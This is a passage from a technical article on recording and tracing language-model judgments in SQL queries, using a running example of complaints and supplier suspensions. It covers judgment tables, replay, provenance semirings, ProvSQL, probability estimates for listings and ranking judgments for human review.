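| `row_version` | 2 | Someone may edit the complaint later |
| `text_sent` | The kettle complaint, in full | The system may have shortened, cleaned or translated the original |
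| `prompt` | The standing instruction and the hazard question | A different wording can change the answer |
| `model_version` | The exact version that answered | A general model name can later refer to a new version |
| `settings` | Temperature 0, cut-off 0.5 | Both can change the answer |
| `raw_answer` | 0.56 | Preserves the model's uncertainty |
| `parsed_answer` | Yes | This is the value that later queries use |
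| `decided_by` | Small model | Cheap and strong models may make different mistakes |
| `reused_from` | Empty | After a cache hit, gives the ID of the earlier judgment |
| `call_id`, `position` | c-310, 7 | Shows which other complaints were in the same prompt |
| `judged_at` | 1 December 2026, 02:11 | Helps to match the call to logs and model changes |

An audit should take the model version from the provider's reply where possible, because the model specified in the query may be only a first choice. *Track model API and provider lineage*, from Databricks, describes services with a primary model and a fallback that takes over if the primary is unavailable. The Databricks lineage graph shows which models a service may use, but not which workloads called the service. The usage log records the model used for each request.

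A simple programming mistake can make the parsed answer disagree with the raw one. Suppose the model replies, "No. The customer says yes, it was hot, but that is normal." A program that looks for the word "yes" anywhere would count this as a hazard. Because the company saved the raw answers, it can correct the program and rerun it on them without paying for new calls. It can also see how many suspensions would disappear if the cut-off were 0.6.

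`decided_by` is needed because one query can use several models. Google Cloud's *Optimize AI function costs with model distillation* describes a cost-saving mode in BigQuery, where Gemini judges a sample of the rows and BigQuery uses the answers to train a smaller model while the query runs. This mode is the default when the user supplies embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. For the clustering method of Hou and colleagues, `decided_by` should be "vote", recorded with the IDs of the sampled complaints used in the vote.

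For cache hits, `reused_from` holds an ID instead of a plain yes or no, so that an auditor can find the complaint the model actually read. Zheng and Yang point out that some caches, such as GPTCache, reuse an answer when a new text is merely similar to an old one, so the kettle complaint might get an answer about somebody else's kettle.

The table must also include the "no" answers and the failed calls, which the analyst's original statement discarded. The company should therefore save all 10,000 judgments first and filter them afterwards:

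```sql
CREATE TABLE hazards AS
SELECT c.complaint_id, c.shipment_id, j.judgment_id
FROM complaints AS c
JOIN judgments AS j
  ON j.row_id = c.complaint_id
 AND j.row_version = c.row_version
WHERE j.query_id = 'q-5521'
  AND j.parsed_answer = TRUE;
```

This statement contains only ordinary conditions, and `hazards` now has a column that links to each judgment. If a built-in function returns too little information to fill the table, the company may have to use a more general function or call the model from its own program. The company should write "unknown" in any column it cannot fill rather than guess.

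### How much space it takes

A Google presentation uses 500 input and 50 output tokens per row in a test of BigQuery's capacity. Zheng and Yang estimate about four bytes per token. At those rates, the text of 10,000 judgments takes 10,000 × 550 × 4 bytes, or 22 MB. Allowing 300 bytes per row for everything else adds 3 MB. The total is 25 MB, about the size of a few phone photos, so storage is not an obstacle to keeping a judgment table at this company.

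Larger jobs need more thought about storage. Google's test processed 9.3 million rows in under six hours, which comes to about 23 GB by the same calculation. The five million judgments for matching complaints with products would contain 11 GB of text, mostly because each complaint is repeated 500 times. Storing each complaint, product description and prompt once, and referring to them by ID, removes nearly all of that text.

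Compression also saves space. Zheng and Yang used the compression program Zstandard to shrink their agent records to a twentieth of their size, while the PostgreSQL database's built-in compression shrank them by less than half. Agent records are very repetitive, so customer complaints would probably shrink less.

### Recording lineage now or working it out later

The analyst's second query counts hazard complaints by supplier and involves no model. A database can record lineage for this kind of query as it runs. While adding up each supplier's complaints, it saves the row number of every complaint it counts, so it can later look up Northgate and immediately return the three rows. Zheng and Yang describe two systems that do this. Titian records lineage for jobs spread over many machines, and Smoke builds the recording into the database's own operations to keep the extra work low. Recording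 still adds some work and storage to every query, including the many whose lineage nobody will ever ask about.

GProM takes the opposite approach and stores no lineage in advance. When somebody asks where a result came from, it rewrites the original query so that the new version returns the contributing rows. For Northgate, the rewritten query would be roughly this:

```sql
SELECT s.supplier, h.complaint_id, s.shipment_id
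FROM hazards AS h
JOIN shipments AS s ON s.shipment_id = h.shipment_id
WHERE s.supplier = 'Northgate';
```

It returns the two complaints about frayed cables and the one about the kettle, as long as the tables have not changed since the count or the database keeps their old versions.

Rewriting the analyst's first query is less reliable, because running it again means calling the model again. If the provider has updated the model and the new version scores the kettle complaint at 0.47, the recomputed lineage would show no reason for complaint 4417 to be in `hazards`, although it is there and contributed to Northgate's suspension. If the provider has withdrawn the model, the rewritten query will not run. Withdrawals are common enough that Databricks suggests using its lineage graph to find the services that would break.

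For most companies, it probably makes sense to record model judgments as they happen and work out the joins and counts later. Once the judgments are saved, the semantic filter becomes an ordinary join that GProM's method can handle. Recording everything, as Smoke and Titian do, is more useful where people trace results all day, for example by clicking on parts of a chart.

### What replay can show

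To replay a judgment, an auditor sends the stored text and prompt to the same model with the same settings and compares the new answer with the old one. A match shows that the model gives this answer to this text, which is some evidence that the stored record is genuine. It is not evidence that the kettle is dangerous, because a model can repeat the same mistake. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the provider may have changed the model without changing its name, the record may be wrong, or the model's answers may vary from run to run.

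Much of that variation depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks each token. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input should always give the same output. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested this in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* by running each of 500 question-text pairs 50 times at temperature 0. For each pair, they measured the share of the 50 answers that belonged to the largest group of matching answers.

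| Model | Exact match | Same meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 94% to 99% | 97% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o | 93% to 99% | 99% to 99.8% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 96% to 99% | 97% to 99% |

The ranges cover three collections of questions. Lin and colleagues conclude that the outputs had the same meaning more than 99% of the time, but their nine figures for meaning average 98.8%, and two are 97%. Another language model judged whether two answers meant the same thing. In a separate test, such models were right about 94% of the time, so some of the measured disagreement may be the judge's error. The tested models date from 2024, and newer ones could be either more or less consistent.

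If 1% of answers differed from the usual one, rerunning the hazard filter on the 10,000 complaints would give about 100 unusual answers. They would probably be concentrated near the cut-off, because a score that varies between 0.49 and 0.51 can change the answer from run to run, while one that varies between 0.97 and 0.99 always gives a "yes". Ten or twenty replays of the kettle complaint would show whether its answer varies. If the model now answers "no" every time, random variation probably doesn't explain the stored "yes", and the auditor should look for a change in the model or a fault in the record.

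Lin and colleagues attribute the variation at temperature 0 to near-ties between possible tokens, where tiny differences in arithmetic can change which token the model picks. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. On a shared service, the order can depend on which other requests the machine is handling. A company that runs its own model can use software that fixes the order, though this usually makes the model slower. A customer of a hosted model generally can't control the order.

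Replay can also show the effect of changing one thing. Before switching to a new model, the company can run it on last month's stored complaints and see which suppliers would gain or lose a suspension. Another such test would be to replay the veterans' grant description without the word "Chinese". Both versions of the description need several runs to distinguish the word's effect from ordinary variation between runs.

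### The privacy cost of keeping the text

Complaints contain names, addresses and sometimes accounts of injuries, and `text_sent` is a second copy of that information. The copy may have different access rules from the original, and a customer who asks the company to delete a complaint will expect it to delete both. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) describes growing pressure on model makers from the European Union's data protection law and its "right to be forgotten", and reports that nobody has a general method for erasing data from a trained model. Erasing a row from a judgment table is easy by comparison, but only if the company knows where all the copies are. In Databricks' inference tables for AI agents, for example, deleting a request from the main log does not delete it from the formatted logs derived from it.

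The company can avoid the second copy by storing the complaint's ID and version and a hash, a short code computed from the exact text that the model received. An auditor can later retrieve that version of the complaint, prepare it the same way and check that its hash matches. This works only while the company keeps old versions of complaints. An ordinary hash also protects short texts poorly, because anyone who has the hash can guess the text and check whether the guess produces the same hash. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this.

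After deleting a customer's text, the company could keep the model's answer, the model version and the time, if the law allows it. It could still count the judgment, but nobody could replay it or check it against what the customer wrote. One compromise is to keep the full text until the period for challenging a suspension has passed, and to restrict access until then. An analyst who works on supplier counts, for example, doesn't need to read what a customer wrote about their son and a hot kettle.

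## Tracing a result to the judgments behind it

With a judgment table, the company can trace the red mark beside Northgate back to three complaints and the three model judgments that put them in `hazards`. That list is Northgate's lineage, but it doesn't show what would happen if one of the judgments were wrong. Northgate reaches the suspension threshold only with all three judgments, but any one of them would keep it on the dashboard. The lineage is the same for both results. To find out what depends on the kettle judgment, an auditor also needs to know how the query combined the rows.

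### Adding and multiplying annotations

Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, devised a general way to record this. They noticed that researchers had solved several database problems separately with nearly the same arithmetic. The problems included counting duplicate rows, handling rows that might not exist, and listing the source rows of a result. In each solution, every input row carries an annotation, such as a number, a formula or a set, and the database works out an annotation for each output row while it runs the query. The rules are short:

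| Step in the query | What it does | Annotation of the output row |
|---|---|---|
| Union | Stacks two tables and merges identical rows | Sum of the annotations |
| Projection | Drops some columns and merges rows that have become identical | Sum of the annotations |
| Join | Pairs rows from two tables | Product of the annotations |
| Selection | Keeps the rows that meet a condition | Old annotation times 1 if the row passes, times 0 if it fails |

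Addition therefore represents alternative ways of getting a row, and multiplication represents rows used together. An annotation of 0 means the row is absent.

The annotations must form a commutative semiring, which is a set with an addition and a multiplication that obey these laws:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a+b &= b+a, & (a+b)+c &= a+(b+c), & a+0 &= a,\\
a\cdot b &= b\cdot a, & (a\cdot b)\cdot c &= a\cdot(b\cdot c), & a\cdot 1 &= a,\\
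a\cdot(b+c) &= a\cdot b+a\cdot c, & a\cdot 0 &= 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

These are the laws of school arithmetic without subtraction or division. They matter because databases rearrange queries to run them faster. Suppose complaints arrive in two tables, one for email and one for phone calls. A database can stack the two tables and then join the result to `shipments`, or join each table to `shipments` and then stack the results. Both plans return the same rows, and the distributive law (the first in the bottom line) ensures they also return the same annotations. Green and colleagues proved that a list of standard rearrangements, such as this one, leaves annotations unchanged exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring.

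The database keeps the most detail when it gives each input row its own variable and leaves the sums and products unevaluated. Each output row then has a polynomial, and an auditor can substitute values for the variables later. Green and colleagues also proved that this substitution gives the same annotations as running the query on those values from the start. An auditor can therefore run the query once and answer any number of "what if" questions without calling the model again.

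### What a list of rows leaves out

In an example from the same paper, a query uses two input rows, r and s, to produce two output rows with the polynomials 2r² + rs and 2s² + rs. The second polynomial means that the query can derive that row in three ways. Two use s twice, and one uses r and s together. Deleting r would therefore remove the first output row but not the second. Lineage is {r, s} for both rows, so it can't show which one would remain.

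Pintor, Costa and Moreira (2025), in *A DBMS-independent approach for capturing provenance polynomials through query rewriting*, place polynomials at the top of a hierarchy, because anyone who has the polynomial can work out the simpler forms by discarding information:

| Form of provenance | Result for 2s² + rs | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 2s² + rs | Nothing |
| Trio provenance | 2s + rs | How many times one derivation uses the same row |
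| Why-provenance | {s} or {r, s} | Also how many derivations use the same set of rows |
| Positive Boolean formula | s | Also any derivation that includes more rows than it needs |
| Lineage | {r, s} | Which rows belong together |

The names can confuse readers of older papers. Green and colleagues used "why-provenance" for the plain set in the last line of the table, but *Provenance and Probabilities in Relational Databases* (Senellart, 2017) uses it for the set of alternatives in the third line. *Provenance Traces* (2008) notes that the 2007 paper glossed over some subtleties in how the older forms fit the framework, which other researchers later clarified.

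### Giving each judgment its own variable

Under these rules, a semantic filter leaves no trace of the model's judgment in the result's annotation. A filter is a selection, so when the model answers "yes", the database multiplies the complaint's annotation by 1, which leaves it unchanged. Replacing the filter with a join to the judgment table, as in the rewritten statement that creates `hazards`, preserves the judgment because each one is then a row with its own variable. This construction follows from Green and colleagues' framework without any changes, although they did not have language models in mind.

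Wu, Flokas and colleagues (2020), in *Complaint-driven Training Data Debugging for Query 2.0*, did the same for conventional classifiers. Their system, Rain, replaces each model call with a "prediction view", a stored table that holds the key of each input row and the model's prediction for it, and builds provenance polynomials over the predictions. When a user points out that a figure on a chart looks wrong, Rain looks for the training examples whose removal would most likely correct the figure. The customer of a hosted language model can't retrain it, but can still use the part of the method that traces the chart back to the predictions. *Lobster* (2025), which describes a system for combining neural networks with logical rules, also uses semirings to attach probabilities or formulas to facts.

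Semantic joins work the same way. *Prune First, Decide Fast* (2026), which describes a database called JEVDB, calls the set of matching pairs a "latent" relation because nobody knows which pairs belong to it until the model has judged them. After that, the company can store one row per pair and use only ordinary joins.

It also helps to add a `versions` table with one row for each combination of model, prompt and settings, and to have each judgment refer to one of its rows. All the judgments made with one combination then share a variable, v, called the version token. *Putting Lipstick on Pig* (Amsterdamer, Davidson and colleagues, 2012) does something similar for workflows built from program modules. Its provenance graph includes each run of a module as well as the rows the module used.

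Suppose that supplier A sent shipment s1, which led to complaints c1 and c2, and supplier B sent shipment s2, which led to complaint c3. The model answered "yes" about all three complaints, in judgments m1, m2 and m3. The following query lists the suppliers with at least one hazard complaint:

```sql
SELECT s.supplier
FROM complaints AS c
JOIN judgments AS j ON j.row_id = c.complaint_id
                   AND j.row_version = c.row_version
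JOIN versions  AS v ON v.version_id = j.version_id
JOIN shipments AS s ON s.shipment_id = c.shipment_id
WHERE j.query_id = 'q-5521'
  AND j.parsed_answer = TRUE
GROUP BY s.supplier;
```

Joining the complaints to their judgments and the version gives three rows, with the annotations c1·m1·v, c2·m2·v and c3·m3·v. The join to `shipments` multiplies the first two by s1 and the third by s2. Finally, the query keeps only the supplier's name, which merges A's two rows and adds their annotations:

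$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{A:}\quad & s_1 c_1 m_1 v + s_1 c_2 m_2 v \;=\; s_1\cdot v\cdot(c_1 m_1 + c_2 m_2)\\
\text{B:}\quad & s_2\cdot v\cdot c_3\cdot m_3
\end{aligned}
$$

Supplier A is on the list because of its shipment, the model version, and either of two complaints together with the judgment on that complaint. Supplier B has only one complaint, so every input in its polynomial is needed to keep it on the list.

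A variable such as m1 represents the whole model call as one step, so it doesn't show which words of the complaint led to the "yes". Lin and colleagues study provenance inside a single call and leave extending it to whole workflows for future research.

### Withdrawing a judgment or a model version

Setting a variable to 0 removes its row. If every other variable is 1 and the auditor uses ordinary addition and multiplication, each polynomial gives the number of hazard complaints that remain:

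| Change | Supplier A | Supplier B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, listed | 1, listed |
| Withdraw m1 | 1, listed | 1, listed |
| Withdraw m3 | 2, listed | 0, not listed |
| Withdraw v | 0, not listed | 0, not listed |

Amsterdamer and colleagues use the term "deletion propagation" for working out how a result would change if an input were deleted. In their example, a car dealer can ask whether a sale would still have happened if one particular Toyota Prius had not been on the lot.

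The last line of the table shows which listings depend on this model version. The company would want to know this if it found a fault in the prompt. The line does not show that the listings are wrong, because a corrected prompt might give the same three answers. The company would have to run the corrected prompt to find out.

The same polynomials are also useful for questions unrelated to deletion. Senellart gives a semiring of security levels, in which adding two levels takes the lower and multiplying them takes the higher. Suppose c1 and c3 are confidential because they describe injuries, and every other row is open to all staff. A's polynomial then evaluates to "open", because c2 is enough to justify the listing, while B's evaluates to "confidential". The company could explain A's listing to any employee without revealing a confidential complaint. Levels of trust in a complaint's source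 can work similarly.

To reduce cost, JEVDB evaluates each distinct input once and reuses the decision, which changes the polynomials when inputs repeat. If c1 and c2 had the same text, A's two complaints would share judgment m1, and the polynomial would be s1·v·m1·(c1 + c2). Withdrawing m1 would then remove A from the list, even though two customers complained. The `reused_from` column in the judgment table makes this sharing visible if the query follows it back to the original judgment.

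The clustering method of Hou and colleagues is harder to represent, because a complaint can get its "yes" from a vote among similar complaints. Amsterdamer and colleagues assume that the output of program code they cannot inspect depends on all of its inputs. On that assumption, the complaint's annotation is the product of all the sampled judgments in its cluster. This exaggerates the dependence, since one changed vote out of 20 would rarely change the result.

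### How likely a listing is to be right

Suppose people check a sample of the model's "yes" answers against the complaints and find that 80% are right. (A later section explains how to measure this figure properly.) Let m1 now stand for the event that the first "yes" is right, and assume that the shipment and complaint records are correct. A's listing is supported if at least one of its two complaints really reports a hazard.

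Putting 0.80 into the polynomial for m1 and m2 gives 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60, which can't be a probability. The sum counts the case in which both judgments are right twice. Green and colleagues avoid this by annotating rows with sets of possible outcomes instead of numbers. Addition combines two sets, multiplication keeps the outcomes they have in common, and only at the end does someone work out the probability of the final set. For A, the final set contains every outcome except the one in which both judgments are wrong. If errors are independent, its probability is

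$$1-(1-0.80)^2 = 0.96.$$

B has one judgment, so its listing is supported with probability 0.80.

Independence is a strong assumption when the same model and prompt produced both judgments. For example, the model may treat any mention of heat as a hazard, and both of A's complaints may be about warm kettles. If A's two judgments are always right or wrong together, the second complaint adds no support and A's figure falls to 0.80.

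The version token can also represent an intermediate case. Suppose the model applies the intended definition of a hazard with probability 0.9. If it does, each "yes" is right with probability 8/9, independently of the others. Otherwise, every "yes" is wrong. A single judgment is still right with probability 0.9 × 8/9 = 0.80, but A's listing is now supported with probability 0.9 × (1 − (1/9)²), or about 0.89.

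### Counts and thresholds

Counts of hazard complaints are harder to annotate than lists of suppliers, because an annotation on a row can show only whether the row exists. If m1 is withdrawn, A's row stays in the table but its count falls from 2 to 1.

As Senellart (2024) recounts, Amsterdamer, Deutch and Tannen solved this problem by annotating the number as well as the row. A's count becomes

$$(s_1 v c_1 m_1)\otimes 1 \;+\; (s_1 v c_2 m_2)\otimes 1.$$

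Each term pairs a contribution to the count, here 1, with the rows that produced it. If m1 is 0, the first term drops out and the count is 1. For a total in euros, a term might end in ⊗ 100 instead. The method works for counts, sums, minimums and maximums because their inputs can be combined in any order or grouping. Averages can't be combined this way, but an auditor can trace the sum and the count separately and then divide.

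Suspension depends on a test applied to the count. In SQL, the usual way to write such a test is a `HAVING` clause, which keeps only the groups that meet a condition:

```sql
SELECT s.supplier
FROM hazards AS h
JOIN shipments AS s ON s.shipment_id = h.shipment_id
GROUP BY s.supplier
HAVING COUNT(*) >= 3;
```

*Provenance of HAVING Queries in Semirings with Monus* (Sen, Karmakar and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is awkward. Adding or multiplying a group's annotations gives a single value that doesn't record how many rows the group had, so there is no count to compare with 3. Earlier work left the comparison as a symbol that people could display but couldn't evaluate in most semirings. GProM, which recomputes lineage on request, treats a `HAVING` clause as an ordinary selection and doesn't record how the result depends on the comparison.

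Sen and colleagues go back to the individual rows. They consider every possible subset of the group, keep the subsets that pass the test and add up their annotations. Each annotation represents the condition that the subset's rows are present and the group's other rows are absent. With an "at least" threshold, extra rows can't make a supplier fail the test, so the conditions about absent rows cancel out in many semirings, including the one for true and false. This leaves a sum over the smallest subsets that pass, which for this company contain three judgments each.

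Supplier C has exactly three hazard complaints, and supplier D has five. With the shipments and complaints left out for brevity, their suspensions have these formulas:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{C:}\quad & v\cdot m_4 m_5 m_6\\
\text{D:}\quad & v\cdot(m_7m_8m_9 + m_7m_8m_{10} + \dots + m_9m_{10}m_{11})
\end{aligned}
$$

D's sum has ten terms, one for each way of choosing three judgments from five. C loses its suspension if the company withdraws any one of its judgments, whereas D stays suspended after losing any two. Northgate's suspension, like C's, depends on every one of its judgments. If both complaints about frayed cables are beyond doubt, the case for suspending Northgate is exactly as strong as the judgment about the kettle.

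With independent errors and a figure of 0.80 for each "yes", C has three true hazard complaints with probability 0.80³ = 0.512. The easiest way to get D's figure is to take the judgments one at a time and keep a running table of how many are right:

| Judgments so far | None right | One right | Two right | Three or more right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.800 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.320 | 0.640 | 0 |
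| 3 | 0.008 | 0.096 | 0.384 | 0.512 |
| 4 | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.154 | 0.819 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.051 | 0.942 |

Each new judgment is right with probability 0.80, so 80% of the probability in each column moves one place to the right, except in the last column, where all of it stays. D therefore has at least three true hazard complaints with probability 0.942. Every red mark on the dashboard looks the same, although C's has only a slightly better than even chance of being correct.

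Correlation affects the four suppliers differently. The middle column below uses the earlier example, in which the model applies the intended definition with probability 0.9.

| Supplier | What has to be right | Independent errors | Partly shared errors | Perfectly correlated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, listed | At least one of two | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| B, listed | The only one | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
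| C, suspended | All three | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| D, suspended | At least three of five | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

Shared errors lower the figures for A and D, which can hold even if some of their judgments are wrong. They raise the figure for C, which depends on all three of its judgments being right, because judgments that share errors also tend to be right together.

These figures leave out complaints that report real hazards but got a "no" from the model. C may have some of these, so the probability that it has at least three true hazard complaints is 0.512 or higher. If C also has 50 complaints with a "no", and each "no" has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, the probability rises to about 0.78.

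Listing every group of three soon becomes unwieldy. A supplier with 200 hazard complaints has 1,313,400 such groups, and a threshold of ten would mean more than 22 quadrillion groups of ten. With a threshold of three, the running table needs only 200 lines for the same supplier. Sen and colleagues credit this shortcut to Ré and Suciu, and it works when the judgments are independent. They are not independent here because they all share the version token v, but the auditor can calculate the figure as though v were certain and then multiply by v's probability.

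Sen and colleagues tested their method on another kind of model judgment. An image-recognition model had labelled about 1.57 million objects in 239,377 pictures, and they stored each label as a row whose probability came from the model's confidence score. They queried for pictures with at least k refrigerators. Tracing the provenance took 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, whatever k was. The older approach joins the table to itself k times, so that each output row corresponds to one group of k objects. That approach was 106 times slower when k was 15, but faster when k was 4 or less, so a company with a rule of three could use either.

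### What a wrong "no" leaves behind

Supplier E has two complaints. In one, a customer writes that the toaster smoked and tripped the fuse, and the model answered "no". The query multiplies the annotation of every "no" row by 0, so this complaint adds nothing to any polynomial. E has no row on the dashboard and therefore no polynomial for an auditor to examine. Every calculation so far starts from a result and checks the judgments that support it. This can expose a false "yes", but the method's main limitation is that it cannot expose a false "no".

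Why-not provenance explains why a row is missing from a result. To get it for supplier E, the auditor removes the condition `parsed_answer = TRUE` from the query, so that "no" judgments have variables too, and sets those variables to 0. With s5 for E's shipment, c12 and c13 for its complaints and m12 and m13 for the judgments, E's formula is

$$s_5\cdot v\cdot(c_{12}m_{12}+c_{13}m_{13}),\qquad m_{12}=m_{13}=0.$$

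E would be on the list if either "no" had been a "yes", so there are two complaints to reread. An auditor can find them only because the judgment table includes the "no" answers.

The number of possible explanations grows quickly when a result depends on a threshold. Suppose three hazard complaints suspend a supplier. If a supplier has two hazard complaints and 50 marked "no", changing any one of the 50 would suspend it. If it has no hazard complaints and 200 marked "no", changing any three would suspend it, which gives the auditor 1,313,400 possible groups to consider.

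Wu and colleagues ran into the same problem with one of Rain's two methods. The user states what a count should have been, and a solver looks for the smallest set of predictions to change. Changing any "no" prediction raises the count by one, so many answers are equally small and the solver returns one of them. In their experiments, the method tended to do worse as the number of possible answers grew. Why-not provenance can give the auditor a list of candidates, but somebody has to read the complaints to find out which ones the model got wrong.

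### Subtraction without negative numbers

Some results depend on the absence of a hazard complaint. Suppose the company also keeps a list of clean suppliers, whose orders get faster approval:

```sql
SELECT supplier FROM shipments
EXCEPT
SELECT supplier FROM hazard_suppliers;
```

Withdrawing m3 removes B from the list of hazard suppliers and so adds it to the clean list. A polynomial with only sums and products can't express this, because with only those operations, removing an input row can never add an output row.

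The usual extension is an operation called monus, written ⊖, which is a subtraction that stops at zero. For numbers, a ⊖ b is a − b or 0, whichever is larger, and for true and false it means "a and not b". In general, a ⊖ b is the smallest value that gives at least a when added to b. B's annotation on the clean list is

$$s_2\ominus(s_2\cdot v\cdot c_3\cdot m_3).$$

When every variable is true, the formula becomes "true and not true", which is false, so B is not on the clean list. If m3 or v is false, the formula is true and B is on the list.

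Monus provides why-not provenance for rows that an `EXCEPT` removes. Senellart illustrates this with a table of seven employees of a spy agency and a query for cities with exactly one employee. The query normally returns nothing, because each of the three cities has at least two employees. With provenance, it returns all three cities, each with a formula for when it would qualify. New York, for example, would qualify if exactly one of its two employees were missing from the table.

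Monus alone leaves the blind spot in place. E is on the clean list because the model answered "no" about both of its complaints. If the list of hazard suppliers comes from "yes" judgments alone, E's annotation is s5 ⊖ 0, which equals s5 and has no variable for either judgment. The auditor again has to give the "no" judgments variables. The annotation then shows that E's place on the clean list depends on both judgments being right.

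The operation also has a quirk. In school arithmetic, multiplication distributes over subtraction, but with monus it sometimes doesn't. Sen and colleagues give an example with one variable:

$$
\begin{aligned}
(x+1)\cdot(x\ominus 1) &= (x+1)\cdot x = x^2+x,\\
(x+1)\cdot x\;\ominus\;(x+1)\cdot 1 &= (x^2+x)\ominus(x+1) = x^2.
\end{aligned}
$$

Because of this, two queries that always return the same rows can have different provenance. Sen and colleagues used computer-checked proofs to correct three published claims about monus. The law does hold for true and false, so an auditor who wants to know only whether a row would appear can ignore the problem. Another approach pairs each variable with a second one for its negation, and *Evergreen* (2026) uses such pairs to check written summaries.

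### ProvSQL

ProvSQL is free software that adds this kind of provenance to PostgreSQL. For the hazard example, the company would switch it on for four tables:

```sql
SELECT add_provenance('shipments');
SELECT add_provenance('complaints');
SELECT add_provenance('judgments');
SELECT add_provenance('versions');
```

ProvSQL adds a column to each table with a random identifier for every row, which serves as the row's variable. Analysts then write their queries as usual. ProvSQL intercepts each query before it runs and adds the steps that combine the identifiers. If the company keeps its data in another kind of database, it could copy the four tables into PostgreSQL for the audit, since they are small.

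ProvSQL stores the formulas as a circuit, a network in which each node is an input row or an operation such as plus or times. Many results can point to the same node, so ProvSQL stores a shared part such as c1·m1·v only once. According to Senellart (2024), the developers first kept the circuit in a database table, which was very slow because every query caused a large batch of updates. They then tried shared memory, which was too small and lost its contents on a restart, and finally used files outside the database.

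ProvSQL provides much of what an audit needs. According to its *Querying with Provenance*, a table created by a tracked query inherits the provenance of its sources. Several steps further down the pipeline, the rows of `hazards` would therefore still lead back to the judgments. If a query adds rows to an existing table that has no provenance column, ProvSQL warns the user that the link is lost. It also supports counts, sums, `HAVING` and `EXCEPT`.

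Some of ProvSQL's behaviour could mislead an auditor. With `HAVING`, a group that fails the test stays in the output with an annotation of zero, so an auditor who counted the output rows would include suppliers below the threshold. If an analyst converts a count to an ordinary number, which some later operations require, the number loses its provenance. If a query ranks suppliers with a window function (a calculation across neighbouring rows), each supplier keeps only the provenance of its own row, although its rank also depends on the other rows. ProvSQL issues a warning in this case.

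In *ProvSQL*, Sen, Maniu and Senellart (2025) measured the overhead of tracking provenance on databases of 1 to 10 GB, using a standard set of business data. Overall, queries took about two to three times as long with provenance, and the ratio stayed nearly constant as the data grew. The supplier queries in this example probably take well under a second, so nobody would notice the difference. Queries with many aggregates are more of a problem. One that calculated eight over the largest table ran out of memory on databases above 2 GB.

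### When exact probabilities take too long

Finding the polynomial is usually much easier than finding its probability, which is difficult when variables occur more than once. In A's formula, v·(m1 + m2), each variable occurs once, so the probability can be calculated from the brackets outwards, one "or" or "and" at a time. In D's formula, each judgment occurs in six of the ten groups, so the groups are not independent.

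Wu and colleagues use a shortcut that ignores this dependence, replacing "x and y" with x·y and "x or y" with 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y) throughout the formula. The answer is exact when every variable occurs once. But for D, the shortcut treats the ten groups as independent, each with probability 0.512, and gives 0.999 instead of 0.942. It would also get A wrong if someone wrote the formula as v·m1 + v·m2, because it would treat the two occurrences of v as different events. Wu and colleagues accept such errors because they need a quick formula for ranking training examples, but an auditor who reports the probability itself can't accept them.

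Calculating the exact probability of a query result is #P-hard in general, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the ways to make a logical formula true. No known method does this quickly in every case. The running table for D avoids this difficulty only because a count over independent judgments has a simple structure. Joins that reuse the same rows in several places can destroy that structure.

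ProvSQL therefore tries three methods in turn to calculate a probability. It first checks whether every variable occurs only once. If not, it tries to divide the circuit into small overlapping pieces, arranged like a tree, that it can solve one by one. If that also fails, it passes the formula to a separate program, which rewrites it in a form that makes the probability easy to calculate but can be exponentially larger. In tests by Sen and colleagues on a 1 GB database, ProvSQL produced provenance for all 29 queries and probabilities for 26. The other three ran out of memory.

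ProvSQL can also estimate a result's probability by repeatedly drawing random values for the variables and checking whether the result holds. With ten thousand draws, the estimate for D would be within about half a percentage point of 0.942 in most runs. That is usually accurate enough, because the 0.80 for each judgment is itself estimated from a sample and may be off by several points.

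## Choosing which judgments a person should review first

Somebody has to read complaints to find out which of the model's answers are wrong. At two minutes each, reading all 10,000 would take 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. Reading only the 1,200 with "yes" answers would take 40 hours. Reviewers should therefore start with the answers that could change a decision if they were wrong.

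### How close a decision is to changing

Meliou, Gatterbauer and colleagues (2010), in *The Complexity of Causality and Responsibility for Query Answers and non-Answers*, defined a measure of this called responsibility. For a given row, let k be the smallest number of other rows that someone would have to remove before removing this one changed the result. The row's responsibility is then

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+k}.$$

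The auditor first decides which rows to question. Here, those are the model judgments, and the auditor assumes the shipment and complaint records are correct.

Each of supplier C's three "yes" judgments is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. Supplier D has five, and two others have to go before any particular one becomes decisive, so k is 2 and each has a responsibility of 1/3. In general, a suspended supplier with n hazard complaints has a responsibility of 1/(n − 2) for each "yes", which takes one short query:

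```sql
SELECT supplier, complaint_id, judgment_id,
       1.0 / (n - 2) AS responsibility
FROM (
  SELECT s.supplier, h.complaint_id, h.judgment_id,
         COUNT(*) OVER (PARTITION BY s.supplier) AS n
  FROM hazards AS h
  JOIN shipments AS s ON s.shipment_id = h.shipment_id
) AS counted
WHERE n >= 3
ORDER BY responsibility DESC;
```

Northgate's three judgments come out at the top, along with those of every other supplier that has exactly three.

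Responsibility also applies to missing results, where k is the smallest number of other rows that someone would have to add. If a supplier has two hazard complaints, each of its "no" answers has a responsibility of 1, because changing any one of them would suspend the supplier. If a supplier has no hazard complaints and at least three "no" answers, each has a responsibility of 1/3. Meliou and colleagues rely on other methods to identify which rows might be missing, but a judgment table that includes the "no" answers already lists them.

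Their main example shows how a ranking can expose a badly written query. A user asks a film database for the genres of films directed by Burton, expecting Tim Burton's dark fantasies, and is surprised to see "Musical". Ten directors and films contributed to that answer. The highest-ranked are *Sweeney Todd*, which really is a Tim Burton musical, and three directors called Burton, so the user can see that the query matched only the surname. No row in the ranking was false, so high responsibility is a reason to check a row but isn't evidence that the row is wrong.

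### Dividing a result among its rows

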